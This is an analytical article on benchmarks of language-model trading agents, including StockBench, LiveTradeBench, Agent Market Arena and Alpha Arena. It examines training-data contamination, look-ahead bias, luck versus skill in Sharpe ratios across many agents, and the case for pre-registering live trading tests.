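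A test period that falls after one model's training cutoff may fall before a newer model's. In a study from November 2026, Wang lists the stated cutoffs of six models. Four of them, including those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (July 2025) and GPT-5.6 Luna (February 2026), come after the end of StockBench's test period. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash and the much older Llama 3.2 3B could take the original test without possibly having been trained on text about that period.

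Chen and colleagues plan to keep moving the test period forward. This solves the contamination problem for each new model, but its score then covers different months from the scores already on the leaderboard. To compare them, the organisers have to rerun the older models on the new period, which is possible only while those models are still available.

### Live tests with simulated money

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models received live prices and news, but their trades were simulated. Each model divided its money among 15 large US stocks and cash. In a separate account, it bet on ten questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays out if an event happens. One question was whether the US would enter a recession in 2025.

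All 21 agents made money on stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, and GPT-4.1 had the highest. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and returns ranged from −58% to +21%. The main results table gives no buy-and-hold return for the stocks, so it doesn't show whether any agent did better than holding them would have.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were guessing at random. They recalculated each agent's return as if it had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier. If the decisions responded usefully to current conditions, the delay should have reduced returns. Returns fell by about 2% on Polymarket, but on stocks a two-day delay improved them by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents were not acting randomly, but the stock result is poor support for this, since two-day-old decisions worked just as well as new ones.

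Agent Market Arena compares agent designs as well as models. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested all 20 combinations of four designs and five models. Each combination decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla, BioMarin (a drug company), bitcoin and ether. The published results cover August and September 2025.

The paper concludes that agents can consistently beat buying and holding. Its results are much more mixed:

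| | Buy-and-hold return | Best agent return | Combinations that beat buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46.9% | 40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | 18.6% | 39.7% | 5 of 20 |

The agents mostly did better only on the asset that fell, where holding nothing would also have done better. The five successes on ether amount to one, because a design called HedgeFundAgent had identical results with all five models, on every asset and to two decimal places. Qian and colleagues attribute its stability to the way it combines the views of many sub-agents, but it seems more likely that the choice of model had no effect on its trades.

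This matters for the paper's other main conclusion, that an agent's design affects its returns more than its model does, because a design that ignores the model will always support that conclusion. Nguyen and Pham rely on the same results as their strongest evidence that coordination between agents matters more than which model they use.

A live test can still have look-ahead bias if the scoring is wrong. The formula in the paper multiplies each day's decision by the price change from the previous day to that day. If an agent decides after seeing the day's price, this would credit it with a move that had already happened. The text refers to next-day returns, so the formula may only contain a notation error. Organisers of live tests still need to check that each decision comes before the price change used to score it.

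Live news can also be late. Two reviewers checked a sample of the daily news summaries and found seven cases in which the article was one or two days old. Such delays make the test slightly harder for an agent but don't leak future information.

### Alpha Arena's real-money seasons

Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1, gives models real money to trade, so the results include actual fees and fills. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues that fixed benchmarks soon end up in training data and stop being informative. The first season tested whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training.

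Alpha Arena's latest completed season is still Season 1.5, from late 2025. A Chinese-language review of both seasons, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), reported in late November 2026 that Season 2 had not started.

| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | 20 November to 3 December 2025 |
| Market | Cryptocurrency futures | Tokens that track US technology stocks |
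| Accounts | 6 models, one account each | 8 models, four accounts each |
| Starting money | $10,000 per account | $10,000 per account |
| Accounts with a profit | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Best account | Qwen3-Max, +22.3% | Grok 4.20, +34.6% |

In Season 1, the models could borrow to take positions of up to 20 times their money. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. DeepSeek v3.1 made 4.9%, and the other four models lost between 31% and 63%. Protos reported the results under the headline *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, but the test was unusually narrow because the models got only numerical market data and no news. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told the news site ForkLog that this was deliberate, even though language models handle such data poorly.

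Trading frequency seems to have contributed to the losses. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades in the season, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and paid fees on each. Sina also notes that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's profit came from the market's overall movement.

Season 1.5 gave each model four accounts with different rules: a baseline, one that required strict stop-losses, one that allowed more borrowing, and one that showed the model its rivals' results. Grok 4.20 earned 34.6% in the account that showed its rivals' results and 3.7%, 1.9% and 0.5% in the other three, according to the news site Aigazine. Each model had only one account per set of rules, so there is no way to tell whether seeing rivals' results helped or the account was lucky. All the accounts together lost about a third of their money.

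Other live contests have had similar results. Sina cites Flat Circle, which follows 11 of them and found that the median model made money in only two.

### Do the winners keep winning?

So far, there is little sign that models that do well in one season or market tend to do well in the next, as they should if the rankings measure skill.

| Test | Good result | Poor result for the same model or design |
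|---|---|---|
| StockBench | GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in May to August 2025 | It ranked last in January to April 2025 |
| LiveTradeBench | GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks (+6%) | It lost 34% on Polymarket and ranked 15th |
| Agent Market Arena | HedgeFundAgent had the highest return on ether (+40%) | It lost 29% on Tesla |
| Alpha Arena | Qwen3-Max won Season 1 (+22%) | It lost about 40% in Season 1.5 |

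These are the most striking reversals, so they exaggerate the pattern. LiveTradeBench allows a fairer check because all 21 models traded both markets on the same days. Yu and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets. With 21 models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.2, so a modest correlation could still exist.

The researchers conclude that each market needs its own strategy. That may be right, but luck in both markets would produce the same result. The Alpha Arena seasons also differed in their assets and rules. DeepSeek v3.1, which came second in Season 1, was also down about 40% in the account values that Aigazine reported after Season 1.5. The two models may never have been good at trading, or may have been good only at trading cryptocurrencies during those 17 days, so their losses don't show that they got worse.

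### The best of twenty agents over 50 days

An annual Sharpe ratio measured over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(50 ÷ 252), or about 2.2. By the formula for the best of many worthless strategies, the best of 20 independent agents with no skill would on average have an annual Sharpe ratio about 1.9 standard errors above zero, or about 4.3.

GPT-4.1's 2.64 in LiveTradeBench is well below this. But the agents weren't independent, since they all held some of the same 15 stocks on the same days, and this lowers the threshold. Suppose every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ. Each agent's luck then has two parts, one that all of them share and one of its own. Only the second part can separate the winner from the rest, so

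expected lead of the best agent over the average ≈ 1.9 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between agents | Expected lead of the best of 20 | Standard deviation of the shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The last column shows why a high correlation doesn't make a good result more trustworthy. A rising market can lift every agent's Sharpe ratio by 2 or more, which makes every agent on the leaderboard look skilled.

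The LiveTradeBench results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between agents' returns. The 21 Sharpe ratios on stocks average 1.43 and have a standard deviation of 0.63, much less than the 2.2 expected if each agent's luck were independent. If the agents were all equally skilled, a correlation of about 0.92 would explain this spread. If their skill differed, luck would account for less of the spread, and the correlation would have to be even higher. GPT-4.1's Sharpe ratio is 1.2 above the average, which is about the lead expected for the luckiest of 21 equally skilled agents.

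A Sharpe ratio can also exceed the luck threshold without showing skill. In Agent Market Arena, the best agent on Tesla had a ratio of 6.47, above the threshold of about 4.7 for 20 independent agents over two months. But buying and holding Tesla had a ratio of 6.00 over the same period, and the agent's lead of 0.47 is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing agents on the same days has a large advantage, because the luck they share cancels out. If two agents' returns have a correlation of 0.92, a test could expect to detect a true Sharpe ratio difference of 0.5 after about two and a half years. If their returns were independent, it would take 32 years.

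### Days that cannot be run again

This advantage disappears when agents trade on different days. As Wang points out, each live day happens once, so a model released next year cannot trade the days behind the current leaderboard. Its results will therefore reflect different market conditions.

Organisers can connect two seasons by keeping some models in both. If model A trades only in the first season, model C only in the second, and model B in both, they can estimate the difference between A and C by adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C. With 50-day seasons and a correlation of 0.92, each lead has a standard error of about 0.9, and their sum has a standard error of about 1.3. This method also assumes that B was equally suited to both markets.

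Saving all the data from a live season doesn't fully solve this either. A researcher could give the same prompts to a later model, but that would turn the live test into a backtest, and the later model may have been trained on text about the season.

Researchers can't repeat a live test to see how much of the result came from chance in the model's replies. To measure that, they have to run several copies of each agent at the same time. This costs more, and in a real-money contest each copy needs its own account.

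### The 91 runs of rta-bench-1

Wang's main study with rta-bench-1 covers 91 runs of six models, with and without disguised names, in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the mostly rising market from January to 11 November 2026. The agents could hold up to ten of the benchmark's 56 stocks, and the simulation charged trading costs and paid interest on cash.

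The table covers the blind runs. The agents' row shows the lowest and highest average return among the six models.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.9% to 25.4% | −8.4% to 1.4% | −0.6% to 8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |

The agents did better than the index in 2022 mainly because they kept an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. In 2020 they mistimed the market, with 69% in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, when prices had largely recovered.

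All six models may have memorized information about 2020 and 2022. Three have stated training cutoffs before 2026, so the latest period tests them on data from after their cutoffs. Those three had average returns between −0.6% and 7.2%, also less than the index fund's.

**Differences between runs.** Runs that differed only in their random seed had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, which is large compared with the 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. If returns are normally distributed across runs, their standard deviation is about 4.6 points. It would then take about three runs per model to distinguish two models 8.7 points apart, but about 19 runs per model if they were 3 points apart. More runs would still show only which model did better in that one market.

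**Alpha.** Wang calculated each run's alpha after subtracting the effects of exposure to the market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, but the standard error for a single run was typically 7.2% a year, so an agent needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive average alpha is probably very small.

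These four exposures accounted for 78% of the median run's return, measured by the size of each part regardless of whether it was a gain or a loss. For example, if the market contributed 6%, growth stocks −1% and alpha −2%, the exposures would account for 7 of the 9 points, or 78%.

**Individual decisions.** A year of returns is one result, but the runs also contain 9,101 purchases and sales. Wang compared each with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile, but six were below the 5th. The random stocks came from the same list of 56, so hindsight in choosing that list doesn't explain the result.

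The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with good news, but good news had almost no correlation with returns over the following week (0.004). When Wang removed the headlines in a separate test with two of the models, returns hardly changed.

All six models were small or mid-size, and the agents had one general prompt, no tools and no long-term memory. The three Claude models were run with only one seed per period. The study therefore provides little evidence about the largest models or about agents with private data or a tested trading signal. It does show that a single run could easily have produced a misleading ranking.

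### What to decide before the first trade

Since a live test can't be repeated, its organisers should publish a plan before it starts. Medical researchers call this pre-registration. It prevents the organisers from choosing the most flattering version of the test after seeing the results.

**Models and prompts.** The plan should give the exact version of each model, the full prompt, the tools and the borrowing limits. Organisers also need a rule for what happens if a company withdraws or updates a model during the test. Wang's experiments show why the prompt has to be fixed in advance. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules raised returns by 7.3 percentage points on average. In a follow-up with one of them, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant, but anyone who chose a prompt after the pilot would probably have added the rules.

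The test plan should state how many copies (seeds) of each agent will run and that the result will be their average. Otherwise, organisers can report the best copy. Grok 4.20's gain of 34.6% was the best of 32 accounts in Season 1.5. Even with no skill, the best of 32 independent accounts would on average be about two standard errors above zero.

Setting the end date in advance keeps a team from stopping when its agent is ahead. If a team checks an agent with no skill at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. A precise closing time also avoids confusion about the final score. For Season 1, ForkLog reported Grok 4's balance as $4,208 and Sina reported about $5,470, possibly because they took the balance at different times.

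The test should compare the agent with buying and holding the same assets, and preferably also with a simple trend rule. The plan must also specify how to measure the result, because different measures can favor different strategies. On Tesla, the best agent in Agent Market Arena had a higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding, but its return was 6 percentage points lower. For a claim of skill in choosing stocks, alpha is a better measure than Sharpe ratio or return.

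The organisers should commit to publishing every run that starts and record each decision publicly before its outcome is known. Alpha Arena's first season did this well because its trades are on a public blockchain that anyone can check.

According to Sina, Nof1 plans to correct some weaknesses of its earlier seasons by running longer tests and adding buy-and-hold and momentum strategies for comparison. Season 2 will also focus on Nof1's own models. This gives Nof1 an interest in the result of its own contest, which makes a published plan more important.

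The length of the test should depend on the size of the claim. If an agent is supposed to beat the market by 3% a year, a single year will almost certainly be inconclusive. Very large claims can be checked much faster. The lowest Sharpe ratio reported for TradingAgents was 5.60, and an agent whose true Sharpe ratio was that high would be expected to reach a t-statistic of 2 after about 32 trading days.
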